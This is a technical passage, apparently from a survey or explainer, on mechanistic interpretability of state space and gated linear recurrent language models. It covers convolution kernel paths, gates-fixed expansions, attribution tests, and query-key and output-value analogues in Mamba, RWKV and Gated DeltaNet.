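Let L₁ and L₂ be two such layers, each adding its output to the residual stream. The stream after both is

x + L₁x + L₂x + L₂L₁x

The last term is the path through both layers. A token that is ℓ steps old may have spent a steps in the first layer's state and the remaining ℓ − a in the second's, so the weight of this path is a sum over all the ways to divide the wait:

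G_ℓ = Σ_a G²_{ℓ−a} G¹_a

The superscripts number the layers. The expression is the convolution of the two layers' kernels. For example, each layer's state could be a single number, with B = C = 1 and a decay of 0.5 in the first layer and 0.8 in the second. At lag 2, both steps of decay can happen in the second layer (0.8² = 0.64), one can happen in each layer (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40), or both can happen in the first (0.5² = 0.25). The path's weight is the sum, 0.64 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.29.

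| Lag | First layer only | Second layer only | Through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 1.157 |

Each layer alone weights the current token most, but the path through both layers weights the previous token most.

With vectors and diagonal states, the path splits further, into one term for each pair of memories. Suppose the first memory reads direction b₁ of the stream and writes direction c₁, with decay μ, and the second has b₂, c₂ and a different decay λ. Their joint term at lag ℓ is

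[(λ^{ℓ+1} − μ^{ℓ+1}) / (λ − μ)] · c₂ (b₂ᵀ c₁) b₁ᵀ

The first factor is a lag profile and the rest is a weight matrix. The number b₂ᵀc₁ measures how much of the first memory's output the second one reads, like the products of output and input weights in a transformer. Multiplying the weight matrix by W_U on the left and W_E on the right gives a table of each input token's effect on each next-token logit.

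This expansion can be written down without recording anything from a run. It also correctly predicts the effect of changing the input, because replacing a token does not change any of the expansion's weights. The frozen expansion of a transformer can fail in this case. However, scalar kernels give the same result in either order, so a lag profile cannot show in which layer a token's information was delayed.

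A purely linear stack is a weak language model, however, because the vector that each past token adds to the logits depends only on the token and its lag. If "keep" two tokens back raises the logit of "mind", it does so by the same amount whether the current token is "in" or "the". A one-layer attention model can distinguish the two cases with skip-trigrams.

### Where exactness ends in real models

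Practical S4 models contain nonlinearities. Gu and colleagues put activation functions between the layers and compare the result to a convolutional network, in which each layer is also linear on its own. The LRU has a gated linear unit after each recurrence, which multiplies one projection of a vector by a sigmoid of another. These nonlinearities act on each position separately, like the MLP layers in a transformer, and the expansion is exact only between one nonlinearity and the next.

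Orvieto and colleagues argue that a linear recurrence is sufficient because nonlinear blocks sit between the layers, and alternating the two can approximate highly nonlinear functions of a sequence. Removing the nonlinear blocks would therefore defeat the purpose of the design.

H3 and Hyena have multiplicative gates inside the layer as well. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, built H3 from two time-invariant recurrences with a multiplication after each. In the matrix notation of Poli and colleagues, the layer computes

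y = D_q S_ψ D_k S_φ v

where S_φ and S_ψ are Toeplitz matrices of fixed kernels, and D_k and D_q are diagonal matrices that hold one gate value per position. Hyena extends the alternation to any number of kernels and gates. *Hyena Hierarchy* swaps the names of keys and values relative to the H3 paper, which matters to anyone who compares the two sets of equations.

*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) analyses a variant with one kernel between two gates, which is the clearest example of what remains exact. The token at position j contributes q_i K_{i−j} k_j v_j to the output at position i. K_{i−j} is set by the model's weights and is the same for every text, while q_i and k_j depend on the text. With input-dependent decay, the weight for the lag i−j also varies with the text.

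### Why a fixed kernel cannot choose by content

*Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2025) describes both attention and recurrent layers as weighted sums of past values. To select a token, a layer must give it a large weight and give uninformative tokens weights near zero. Which tokens are informative depends on the query, but the weights of a time-invariant convolution depend only on the lag.

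A test called associative recall shows the difficulty. The model reads pairs of keys and values, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the keys, and must return that key's value. The answer is seven tokens back if the last token is "a" and five tokens back if it is "c". A fixed kernel has the same weights at lags 5 and 7 in both cases, so it mixes the four values in the same proportions whichever key comes last.

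Fu and colleagues give explicit weights with which a single H3 layer solves the task, using one head per key. The head for "a" works as follows:

1. The first recurrence shifts its input by one token. Applied to a signal that marks "a", it outputs a nonzero number exactly where the previous token was "a".
2. The layer multiplies this output by the value at the current position. Only the "2" that follows "a" gets through.
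3. The second recurrence has a decay of exactly 1, so it holds the "2" for the rest of the text.
4. The layer multiplies what the second recurrence returns by a query that is nonzero only when the current token is "a". At the final "a" the head outputs "2", and the heads for the other keys output zero.

The shift plays the same role as the previous-token head in a transformer's induction circuit. One kernel looks back a single step and the other weights all lags equally, so all of the selection happens in the two multiplications, whose effects a path expansion cannot determine from the weights alone.

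Trained two-layer models show the same division, though less sharply. On associative recall, where guessing scores 25 percent, S4D reached 86.0 percent and H3 99.8. On an induction task, which asks for the token that followed an earlier special marker, S4D reached 35.6 percent and H3 100. Gated State Spaces, whose only gate comes after the kernel and so cannot control what is stored, reached 6.8 percent on the induction task, barely above the 5 percent from guessing. S4D's score on associative recall also shows that the nonlinear layers between fixed kernels can partly make up for the kernels' limits.

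How far S4-type models trail transformers in ordinary language modelling depends on the comparison. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. S4D reached 24.9, H3 21.0 and a transformer 20.6. The gap was much smaller in the original S4 experiments, where a model with 249 million parameters reached 20.95 on Wikipedia text and its transformer baseline reached 20.51.

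### What researchers have read from trained kernels

Very little interpretability work examines these kernels directly. Several papers plot kernels, and Wu and Verma's group published a single-layer study. A month later, *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) slightly overstated the gap by claiming that no interpretability studies of convolution-based state space models exist.

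Kernels are easiest to interpret on images, where a lag corresponds to a position relative to the current pixel. Gu, Goel and Ré trained S4 on Path-X, a task in which the model reads a 128 by 128 pixel image as one long sequence and decides whether a path joins two markers. When they reshaped the kernels into images, first-layer kernels covered only a few nearby rows, while last-layer kernels spanned all 16,384 pixels. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) found a much more local solution in S4D models that classify small photographs. The photographs are 32 pixels wide, and the kernels peaked at multiples of 32, where a lag of 32 reaches the pixel directly above. With only its first recurrent layer left, the model kept almost everything it had learned about the sequence.

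In *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained single-layer models to detect security flaws in program code and used frequencies to interpret them. The strongest oscillation in a plain S4D layer had a period of five to six tokens. With a convolution and a multiplicative gate before the layer, the period was about 50 tokens, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 87.0 to 88.0. They conclude that plain S4D learns only short-range dependencies.

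The inference is doubtful. A kernel's frequency comes from the angles θ and its reach from the sizes r, and Orvieto and colleagues stress that the two are independent. A kernel that oscillates every five tokens can therefore still reach back hundreds of tokens. The one-point gain is also small, and a plain convolution with no recurrence scored 87.7.

Wu and colleagues extended the method to CodeSSM, a 12-layer model with one forward and one backward kernel per layer. They sorted the kernels by whether low or high frequencies dominate. After fine-tuning on type inference (predicting the types of variables), the forward kernels of layers 1 and 4 had shifted towards higher frequencies. They attribute the model's weak results on that task to this shift.

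They then changed the architecture to address the problem they had diagnosed. A parallel convolution over three neighbouring tokens raised a code-search score from 25.3 to 30.3 and the type-inference F1 from 59.2 to 60.0. Using eight kernels instead of a single shared one gave higher scores still, 31.3 and 61.2. These gains are good evidence that the original model had too few kernels, and weaker evidence that the frequency shift caused its failures.

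These studies all analyze kernels one layer at a time. They don't convolve the kernels of successive layers to get the lag profile of a longer path, and the nonlinearities between layers in the models they examine would interrupt such a path anyway.

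## What does an expansion with the gates held fixed show?

Layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet compute their decays from the text, so the weights alone don't determine their paths. But if we run the model on one text, record every gate, and treat the recorded values as constants, each layer becomes linear in the values it stores, and its output splits into one term for each past token. This gates-fixed expansion reproduces the model's output exactly on the recorded text. It can mispredict the output when the text changes, and some of these errors in recurrent layers have no counterpart in attention.

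### Unrolling one layer

Take the general update S_t = S_{t−1} M_t + v_t k_tᵀ, with any write gate folded into the key. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

S_1 = v_1 k_1ᵀ

S_2 = v_1 k_1ᵀ M_2 + v_2 k_2ᵀ

S_3 = v_1 k_1ᵀ M_2 M_3 + v_2 k_2ᵀ M_3 + v_3 k_3ᵀ

Each write passes through the multipliers of all later tokens. Reading the state at position i with the query q_i gives

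y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = k_jᵀ M_{j+1} ⋯ M_i q_i

where j runs over the tokens up to and including i. The coefficient a_ij is a single number that combines the source token's key, every decay in between and the present query. It takes the place of the attention weight, so holding the gates fixed in this sense means fixing the keys and queries as well as the decays.

In Mamba-2 each multiplier is a number α_t, and the coefficient is α_{j+1} ⋯ α_i Δ_j k_jᵀ q_i. Because α_t = exp(Δ_t A), the product of decays equals the exponential of A times the sum of the step sizes between the two tokens. Mamba-1 has a different decay rate for each pair of a value coordinate c and a key coordinate n, so every value coordinate has its own coefficient:

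a_ij[c] = Σ_n q_i[n] exp(A[c,n] (Δ_{j+1}[c] + ⋯ + Δ_i[c])) Δ_j[c] k_j[n]

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derived this form and treated the table of coefficients as an implicit attention matrix. Its entries can be negative and its rows need not sum to one, because no softmax is applied. A Mamba layer also has far more of these matrices than a transformer layer has heads. A small vision model the paper cites has 384 channels per layer, against 3 heads in a comparable transformer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025) extended this interpretation to RWKV and other gated networks and included most of the components around the recurrence. The fuller version explained Mamba's outputs better.

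Those other components need freezing too. The output gate becomes a diagonal matrix of recorded values, and a normaliser becomes division by a recorded number. The SiLU activation applied before the state update becomes linear once its sigmoid factor is held constant. The short convolution is already linear, but it spreads each token over several writes. With a window of four, a token enters the state at four successive steps, and each write has its own set of later decays.

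### Paths through several layers

Leaving the convolution aside, the matrix that carries token j's residual vector to position i is

P_ij = a_ij W_O D_i E_j W_V

Here E_j holds the frozen activation factors at the source, and D_i holds the frozen output gate and normaliser at the reading position. With the normalisation before each layer frozen as well, the stream after two layers is

x_i + Σ_j P¹_ij x_j + Σ_j P²_ij x_j + Σ_j Σ_m P²_im P¹_mj x_j

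The superscripts number the layers, and m runs over the positions from j to i. At position m, the information moves from the first layer's state to the second's. For a token 100 steps back, a path through two layers has 101 possible handover positions, and a path through three layers has 5,151 ways to place its two handovers.

An attention-only transformer has as many handovers, but they all use the same pair of OV matrices. The sum over m therefore collapses into one combined attention pattern times one weight matrix, which makes a virtual head. In the gated case, D_m from the first layer and E_m from the second stand between the weight matrices and change with m, so the path's total is a weighted sum of a different matrix for each handover. The sum collapses in the same way only if these gates are scalars.

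### What the delta rule adds

With scalar decays, the order of the tokens between source and reader does not matter. In Gated DeltaNet it does. Sieber and colleagues list its coefficient among those of other recurrent layers, and in the notation used here it is

a_ij = α_{j+1} ⋯ α_i β_j k_jᵀ (I − β_{j+1} k_{j+1} k_{j+1}ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ) q_i

The decays still commute, so they can move to the front, but the matrices in brackets generally do not commute. Each of these matrices removes part of what earlier tokens stored under a similar key.

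Suppose there is no decay, every β is 1, and the first two keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Before the second token arrives, a query of (1, 0) returns the first value with coefficient 1. The second token changes the first value's stored key from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The same query now returns the first value with coefficient 0.64, and a query equal to the second key returns none of it. A query of (0, 1), which returned nothing before, now returns the first value with coefficient −0.48. If a third token with key (0, 1) follows, it removes this negative component. If that token instead comes before the second one, it removes nothing, and the −0.48 remains at the end.

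Multiplying out the brackets shows what kind of path this is. Apart from the decays and β_j, the coefficient begins

k_jᵀ q_i − Σ_t β_t (k_jᵀ k_t)(k_tᵀ q_i) + …

The first term is the ordinary match between key and query. Each term in the sum passes through one intermediate token t and is large when t's key resembles both the source key and the query. Further terms pass through two or more intermediate tokens, and the total number of terms doubles with each additional token of distance.

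The expansion can attribute erasure to either the old token or the new one. In the form above, erasure reduces the old token's coefficient. One can instead treat β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) as the new token's write. In the example, the second token then writes v_2 − 0.6 v_1, where −0.6 v_1 is its negative contribution for what it erased, and the first token keeps its full coefficient. Both versions give the same output for every query, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one.

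### A three-token example

The simplest recurrence with a decay has a single number as its state, s_t = d_t s_{t−1} + u_t. Let the inputs be 2, 1 and 3, and let the decay be 0.5 at the second token and 0.8 at the third. The state goes from 2 to 2 and then to 4.6. Unrolled, the final value is

2 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 = 0.8 + 0.8 + 3

If we replace token 2 with a token that also writes 1 but sets a decay of 0.1, token 1's share falls to 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the final state is 3.96. (In Mamba, the larger step size would also strengthen the write.) The expansion with gates recorded on the original text predicts no change, because token 2 still writes the same value. Recording the gates again gives the right total, but the drop of 0.64 appears in token 1's share, although only token 2 changed. Token 2's share is 0.8 in both recordings.

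Predictions about deleting a token can also be wrong in the other direction. The original expansion gives token 2 a contribution of 0.8, which suggests that the state would fall to 3.8 without it. But without token 2 nothing halves the first input, so the state is 2 × 0.8 + 3 = 4.6, the same as before. Token 2 added 0.8 through its own input and removed 0.8 by halving the first, but the fixed-gate expansion includes only the addition.

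### Frozen decays and frozen attention

Researchers who trace circuits in transformers accept a similar limitation. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and add an error term wherever their replacement for an MLP layer differs from the original. The resulting model matches all of the real model's activations and logits exactly on the chosen prompt. They distinguish this match from mechanistic faithfulness, their term for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations. Their perturbation experiments generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

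One of their graphs contains a likely counterpart to token 2. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost none from "National". They suspect that "National" matters mainly by influencing where the model attends, and the graph leaves out that influence.

On the recorded text, the two kinds of freezing are equally good. Both are exact and make a layer's output linear in its values, but both omit how the coefficients arose. The recurrent version needs fewer recorded numbers, because one decay per token determines the decay factor for every pair of tokens.

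For the same reason, each recorded number affects many coefficients. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the decay at token 500 multiplies about 250,000 of them, one for each pair of an earlier source and a reader at or after token 500. Changing a token also affects many attention weights through the softmax, but within one head and one reading position it scales all the other tokens' weights by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Changing a decay scales only the coefficients of earlier tokens, which changes their weight relative to more recent ones.

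The recurrent expansion is most misleading when it gives a coefficient of zero to the token with the largest effect on the output. If an attention head gives a token no weight at some position, deleting that token leaves the head's output there unchanged, provided the other vectors stay the same. In a recurrent layer, a token can write under a key that the current query does not match, and so contribute nothing, while its decay clears the state. Later queries cannot recover what was cleared.

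### Near-perfect reconstructions

Several studies confirm that whole transformers become linear when their nonlinear factors are frozen. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the softmax, the normalisation and one factor of each gated activation, then computed the derivative of the output with respect to every input embedding, which gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing the products reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The ordinary derivative, which lets those factors vary, did not reproduce the output.

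Errors this small are what rounding would produce, so the result mainly confirms that the algebra and the code are right. Golden also found that, for "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices had very low rank and their leading output directions corresponded to words such as "most", the model's top prediction. But the matrix for each token depends on the whole text, and the reconstruction holds only at the exact input, not at nearby ones.

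Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, assemble the same kind of object explicitly, as an array that links every coordinate of every input token to every coordinate of every output token. They replace an activation function φ(z) by the recorded ratio φ(z)/z, multiplied by z. They also prove a bound on the error when the input moves from X to X + ε:

error ≤ ‖T‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

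F is the transformer and T is the frozen operator. The bound is weaker than it looks, because any linear operator that is exact at X satisfies it, however badly it predicts. Since T is exact at X, its error after the move is the difference between the change it predicts and the change that occurs. The bound is the sum of the largest possible sizes of these two changes. In the three-token example, the frozen expansion predicts no change, the state changes by 0.64, and the bound allows that whole error.

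A method can also produce exact sums despite a mistake in its code. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, built an attribution method for VMamba, an image model with Mamba-style layers, and checked that its contributions added up at every stage. They then deliberately added four bugs to their code. One, a wrong derivative for the SiLU, left every sum correct, and only a separate comparison with the model's gradient revealed it.

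Exactness also does not determine which factor to freeze. A gated activation multiplies two signals, and either can carry the path while the other is held constant. Both choices reproduce the output but give different matrices. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their linearisations for simplicity.

### Tests that change the input

A common test ranks the input tokens by their contributions, masks them in that order, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Atad and colleagues masked up to 30 percent of the input and compared the final hidden states. On BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, their best ranking scored 0.158, while rankings based on simpler combinations of attention matrices all scored below 0.09. For models that predict the next token, *TensorLens* rankings still came first or second, but Atad and colleagues call these findings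 less conclusive. They suggest that such models rely mostly on nearby tokens, which may make masking less informative.

Their second test comes closer to testing whether a frozen operator works on inputs other than its own. They averaged the operators from three sentences that expressed the same relation, such as where people in an occupation work, and applied the average to new subjects. For most relations, the averaged operator matched the answers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, more often than an earlier linear method did. For some relations, including typical ages for an occupation, both methods were close to random guessing. The array needs so much memory that they tested only models of up to about one billion parameters.

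Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on a recurrent model in *MambaLRP*. They start from gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, and show that in Mamba these products do not add up to the output. One cause is that the decay, key and query depend on the input, which adds a term to the derivative. They remove this term by treating all three as constants, so each step becomes an S4-like update with its own fixed matrices. They also freeze the sigmoid inside the SiLU. For the output gate, they split the credit equally between the two signals that the gate multiplies together, which worked better in their tests than freezing one of them.

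They scored each ranking by removing inputs from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's logit. A higher score means the ranking better separates important inputs from unimportant ones.

| Rule left out | Movie reviews (SST-2) | Images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| freezing the SiLU's sigmoid | 1.943 | 4.618 |
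| splitting credit at the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| freezing decay, key and query | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the recurrence's parameters was by far the most important step, even though freezing the decay gave the wrong answer in the three-token example. The two results are compatible because this experiment compared freezing with taking a derivative, which describes the effect of tiny changes, while the test removes whole words and image patches. A gate's slope at one point probably predicts the effect of such large changes poorly. The experiment therefore shows that freezing the gates ranks inputs better than following their gradients does, but it does not show how much of a token's effect passes through the gates.

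Kakati and Puhan measure that part by comparing the input with a reference input. When both factors of a product ab change, Kakati and Puhan assign each factor its own effect and half of the joint effect. In our example, the reference is the original three tokens and the input is the version with the lower decay. Only the decay differs, so it receives the whole −0.64, which can then be traced to token 2, the token that set the decay.

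On VMamba, this method ranked pixels better than MambaLRP when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour, but not reliably better when it replaced them with a blurred image. Kakati and Puhan warn that contributions that add up exactly may not predict the effect of intervening on one mechanism. Including the gates makes the contributions add up, but several gates and values can still interact, and how credit for their joint effect is divided depends on the chosen rule.

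### Editing the state instead of the text

If someone edits the state of an input-gated layer directly and keeps the text the same, every gate in that layer keeps its recorded value, so the frozen gates are still correct there. In the three-token example, adding 1 to the state after the first token raises the final state by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as the expansion predicts. But later layers receive the changed output, so their gates can shift.

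Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, uses this property in Gated DeltaNet. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary and rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few entries at a time. Young's entries, called atoms, are matrices of the form v wᵀ, the same shape as a single write to the state. Suppose one adds a small multiple ε of an atom at token t₀. In the difference between the edited and the original run, all later writes cancel, and only the multipliers act on the edit. Young approximates the resulting change in a token's logit at position t as

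Δlogit ≈ ε G (wᵀ q_t)(vᵀ u), with G = α_{t₀+1} ⋯ α_t

where u is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The three factors say how much of the edit survives, how strongly the present query reads it, and how far its content favours the token.

The formula simplifies the exact expansion in two places. It drops the erasing matrices, which is safe only if w is nearly orthogonal to the keys of later tokens, and it treats the later layers as if they passed v on unchanged. (The paper's equations also mix two orientations of the state matrix. The version here follows its formula for reading the state.)

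Young tested the formula on one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with Gated DeltaNet layers, using 50 atoms, four edit sizes and 500 prompts for each combination. The median R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.98. Young describes the formula in the main text as free of fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, he fitted G by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and output token. The high R² is therefore good evidence for the form of the formula, but much weaker evidence that the recorded decays alone predict the size of the effect. The formula also fits well only for the tokens the edit affects most, and R² drops to about 0.05 for the token ranked fiftieth.

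The formula did worse on other tests. In 2,000 edits at single positions, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6 percent of the time, but the predicted and measured sizes correlated at only 0.16. On Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen3.5-4B, R² was slightly negative, which is worse than always guessing the average. Young attributes these failures to architectures with different gates. That cannot explain the result on the larger Qwen model, which also uses Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2's recurrence has no erasing matrices to drop, so the product of decays describes the surviving edit exactly. The problem more likely lies after the state, in the output gate and the later layers.

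A replacement test addresses a simpler question, whether an atom can stand in for a real write. At 4,851 positions across three layers, Young replaced the model's write with the most active learned atom, replaced it with a random atom, or deleted it, and measured how far the model's final predictions moved. The learned atom changed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4 percent of positions. In layer 9, the median divergence from the original predictions was 0.40 for the learned atom, 1.09 for deletion and 2.02 for a random atom. In layer 1, the learned atom was a poor copy of the write, with a divergence of 2.07 against 2.82 for deletion. The learned atom also beat deletion at 88.1 percent of positions on Mamba-2, but at only 48 percent on Qwen3.5-4B.

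Young also used the formula to choose edits that should make the model produce a given token. Writing the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of a normal write, raised the share of continuations containing the token from 8.3 to 25.0 percent across all token groups, and from 33.3 to 100 percent for tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. Doubling that strength reduced the overall share to 16.7 percent. The same procedure had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

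## Do recurrent layers have query-key and output-value matrices?

The gates-fixed expansion gives each pair of tokens a coefficient a_ij but does not explain its size. In a transformer, the QK matrix explains the size from the weights, and the OV matrix describes the content that moves. Recurrent layers have counterparts of both matrices, but in most of these layers the product includes a quantity that depends on the text, so the weights alone give only a partial explanation.

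### Deriving the two products

Linear attention, the recurrent layer without decay, is the simplest case. Its keys, queries and values are k_j = W_K x_j, q_i = W_Q x_i and v_j = W_V x_j, and an output matrix W_O returns the result to the residual stream. Token j then contributes

(x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j) · W_O W_V x_j

to the stream at position i. The bracket contains the QK matrix of an attention head, and the other factor contains its OV matrix. Because no softmax turns the scores into weights, the formula holds for every text without any recorded patterns.

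Decay puts the state's multipliers inside the score:

a_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ (M_{j+1} ⋯ M_i)ᵀ W_K x_j

If each multiplier is a single number per head, as in Mamba-2 and the mLSTM, the decays move to the front and leave W_QᵀW_K whole. If each multiplier is diagonal, as in RWKV-6, the score splits into one term for each key coordinate n:

a_ij = Σ_n d_ij[n] (w^Q_n · x_i)(w^K_n · x_j)

Here w^Q_n and w^K_n are the nth rows of W_Q and W_K, and d_ij[n] is the decay that coordinate n accumulates between the two tokens. The weights determine everything in each term except d_ij[n]. Some coordinates fade faster than others, so the layer matches a query against recent tokens on all coordinates, but against distant tokens only on the coordinates that fade slowly.

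The delta rule adds a second matrix, the key-key matrix W_KᵀW_K, which has no counterpart in an attention head. The rule's correction terms contain the factor k_jᵀk_t, where t is a token between the source token j and the token reading from it. If keys are linear in the stream, this factor equals x_jᵀ W_KᵀW_K x_t, so the matrix determines which later tokens erase what an earlier token stored.

### What each architecture shares between heads

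In Mamba-1, one matrix W_C produces the queries and one matrix W_B the keys for all channels, as the value coordinates are usually called. Each channel c has its own step sizes and decay rates, so its score is

Δ_j[c] · u_iᵀ W_Cᵀ D_ij[c] W_B u_j

where D_ij[c] is a diagonal matrix of accumulated decays and u is the signal after the short convolution and the SiLU. The OV part of a channel has rank one, because the channel reads through one row of the input projection and writes along one column of the output projection. Dao and Gu describe this as a head dimension of 1, compared with 64 or 128 in Mamba-2.

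The decay matrix matters less the closer its entries are to 1. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) point out that when the decays and step sizes are all close to 1, every channel has the same score, u_iᵀ W_CᵀW_B u_j. They used this to help Mamba learn to copy strings, which transformers do much better. They started training with decays near 1 and W_CᵀW_B near the identity matrix, so that similar vectors would match. A Mamba-2 with 32 key coordinates then copied longer strings about as well as one with the usual initialization and 512 key coordinates. In Mamba-1, nearly all the benefit came from changing the decays rather than W_CᵀW_B.

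Trockman and colleagues also found layers with correlated W_C and W_B and very slow decay in a pretrained 48-layer Mamba, so training on ordinary text alone can produce this structure. But a Mamba layer initialised this way still copied somewhat better than true linear attention with the same number of key coordinates, so W_CᵀW_B does not account for everything the layer does, even in this favourable case.

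In Mamba-2, all the heads in a layer usually share their keys and queries. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows that each head's coefficient is a query-key product multiplied by a mask of decays, so heads that share keys and queries have the same QK matrix. They still differ in their values, in how strongly they write each token and in how fast their state decays. A transformer layer can match names with one head's QK matrix and rhymes with another's, but a Mamba-2 layer has to fit both kinds of match into one dot product, which its heads can only reweight.

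*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) compares ways of sharing keys, queries and values across heads in a simplified Mamba-2 trained to look up stored facts. With the total width and the number of key coordinates per head fixed, Mamba-2's own scheme did as well as a single head. Giving each head separate keys, queries and values improved recall but required more parameters. Two other schemes in which the heads share values did worse.

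RWKV, the mLSTM and Gated DeltaNet have explicit query, key and value projections, although the query in RWKV is called the receptance. The mLSTM of xLSTM 7B is the closest to an attention head. It projects the normalised stream directly, so W_QᵀW_K is an exact bilinear form in the vectors the layer reads. Only the forget gates and the source token's input gate multiply this form.

| Layer | Between the query and key weights | Output-value part | What else acts on keys and queries |
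|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | diagonal decay, different for each channel | rank one per channel | convolution and SiLU before the weights |
| Mamba-2 | one number per head | one matrix per head | convolution and SiLU after the weights |
| RWKV-6 | diagonal decay | one matrix per head | input-dependent token shift |
| RWKV-7 | diagonal decay and erasure | one matrix per head, plus a share of the first layer's value | fixed token shift; erasure rate scales the key |
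| Gated DeltaNet | one number per head, times erasing matrices | one matrix per head | convolution, SiLU and scaling to unit length |
| mLSTM (xLSTM 7B) | one number per head | one matrix per head | nothing |

All six layers also have an output gate between W_V and W_O. The gate splits the OV matrix into rank-one pieces whose weights depend on the text, as a diagonal decay does to the QK matrix. In Mamba-1, each channel's OV part is already a single rank-one piece, so the gate only scales it.

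### Where the convolution and the activation get in the way

The score is bilinear in the inputs to the keys and queries. In Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, a short convolution of width four makes each of these inputs depend on four residual stream vectors rather than one. One QK matrix therefore becomes 16, one for each pair of offsets, and one OV matrix becomes four. The expansion has more terms but is still exact, because the convolution is linear.

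The SiLU is a bigger problem because its sigmoid factor puts a text-dependent diagonal matrix on each side of the product. So even with all decays set to 1, a standard Mamba layer has no counterpart to the table of scores that Elhage and colleagues computed for one-layer transformers, unless we remove the activation or fix its sigmoid at the values it takes on a particular text.

RWKV-7's token shift is easier to handle because it works like a convolution of width two with no activation. It therefore produces four QK matrices, and the only text-dependent factor on the keys themselves is the erasure rate, which also scales the written key.

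### A Mamba layer reduced to its linear core

Koren and colleagues simplified Mamba enough to read its full circuit. Their model has a single layer, with no output gate, activation, normalisation, bias, residual connection or step size, and its decay is 1 everywhere. It consists of an embedding E, an input projection P_in, a convolution of width two, the key and query weights W_B and W_C, the state, an output projection P_out, and Eᵀ as the unembedding.

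They trained it on associative recall with several queries per sequence. After a list of pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", the keys return among random tokens, and the model has to output the value of each. Koren and colleagues first wrote down weights that solve the task:

1. The input projection makes two copies of each token's vector.
2. The convolution delays the first copy by one token, so that position t holds the pair (x_{t−1}, x_t).
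3. The key weights read the delayed copy, and the query weights read the other one.
4. The state stores each pair under its key. At "7", the key is "C".
5. When "C" appears again, its query matches that key, and the output projection passes on the undelayed half of the stored pair, "7".

The output is y_t = Σ_τ x_τ (x_{τ−1}ᵀ x_t). With one-hot vectors the matching is exact, but the state needs one key coordinate per vocabulary token. A second version compresses the tokens with random-looking projections that keep different tokens nearly orthogonal. It needs far fewer dimensions, but each wrong match adds a little noise.

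### Why only basis-invariant products count

A trained model could use exactly this circuit without having any of these weights, because the coordinates of its embedding, like those of its state, are arbitrary. Rotating the embedding and undoing the rotation in the neighbouring projections changes the matrices but not the outputs. A mismatch between a trained W_B and the predicted one therefore isn't evidence against the circuit, and a test has to use quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

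Koren and colleagues obtain them by multiplying the weights along each complete route. Let ξ_t be the pair of one-hot vectors (x_{t−1}, x_t), and let W_0 and W_1 be diagonal matrices of the convolution's weights for the previous and the current token. They define

Ê = (W_0 P_in E | W_1 P_in E)

G_vv = Eᵀ P_out Ê, G_kq = (W_B Ê)ᵀ (W_C Ê)

and the output of the whole model becomes

y_t = Σ_τ G_vv ξ_τ (ξ_τᵀ G_kq ξ_t)

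which is a cubic polynomial in the token vectors. G_kq and G_vv are the QK and OV tables of a one-layer transformer, extended to pairs of adjacent tokens. Together they determine the output completely, so two models with the same tables compute the same function. One ambiguity remains, since doubling one table and halving the other changes nothing.

The hand-built circuit predicts that three of the four blocks of G_kq are zero:

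| | Reader's previous token | Reader's current token |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored pair's previous token** | 0 | identity |
| **Stored pair's current token** | 0 | 0 |

In G_vv, the block for the stored pair's previous token should be zero and the block for its current token should be the identity.

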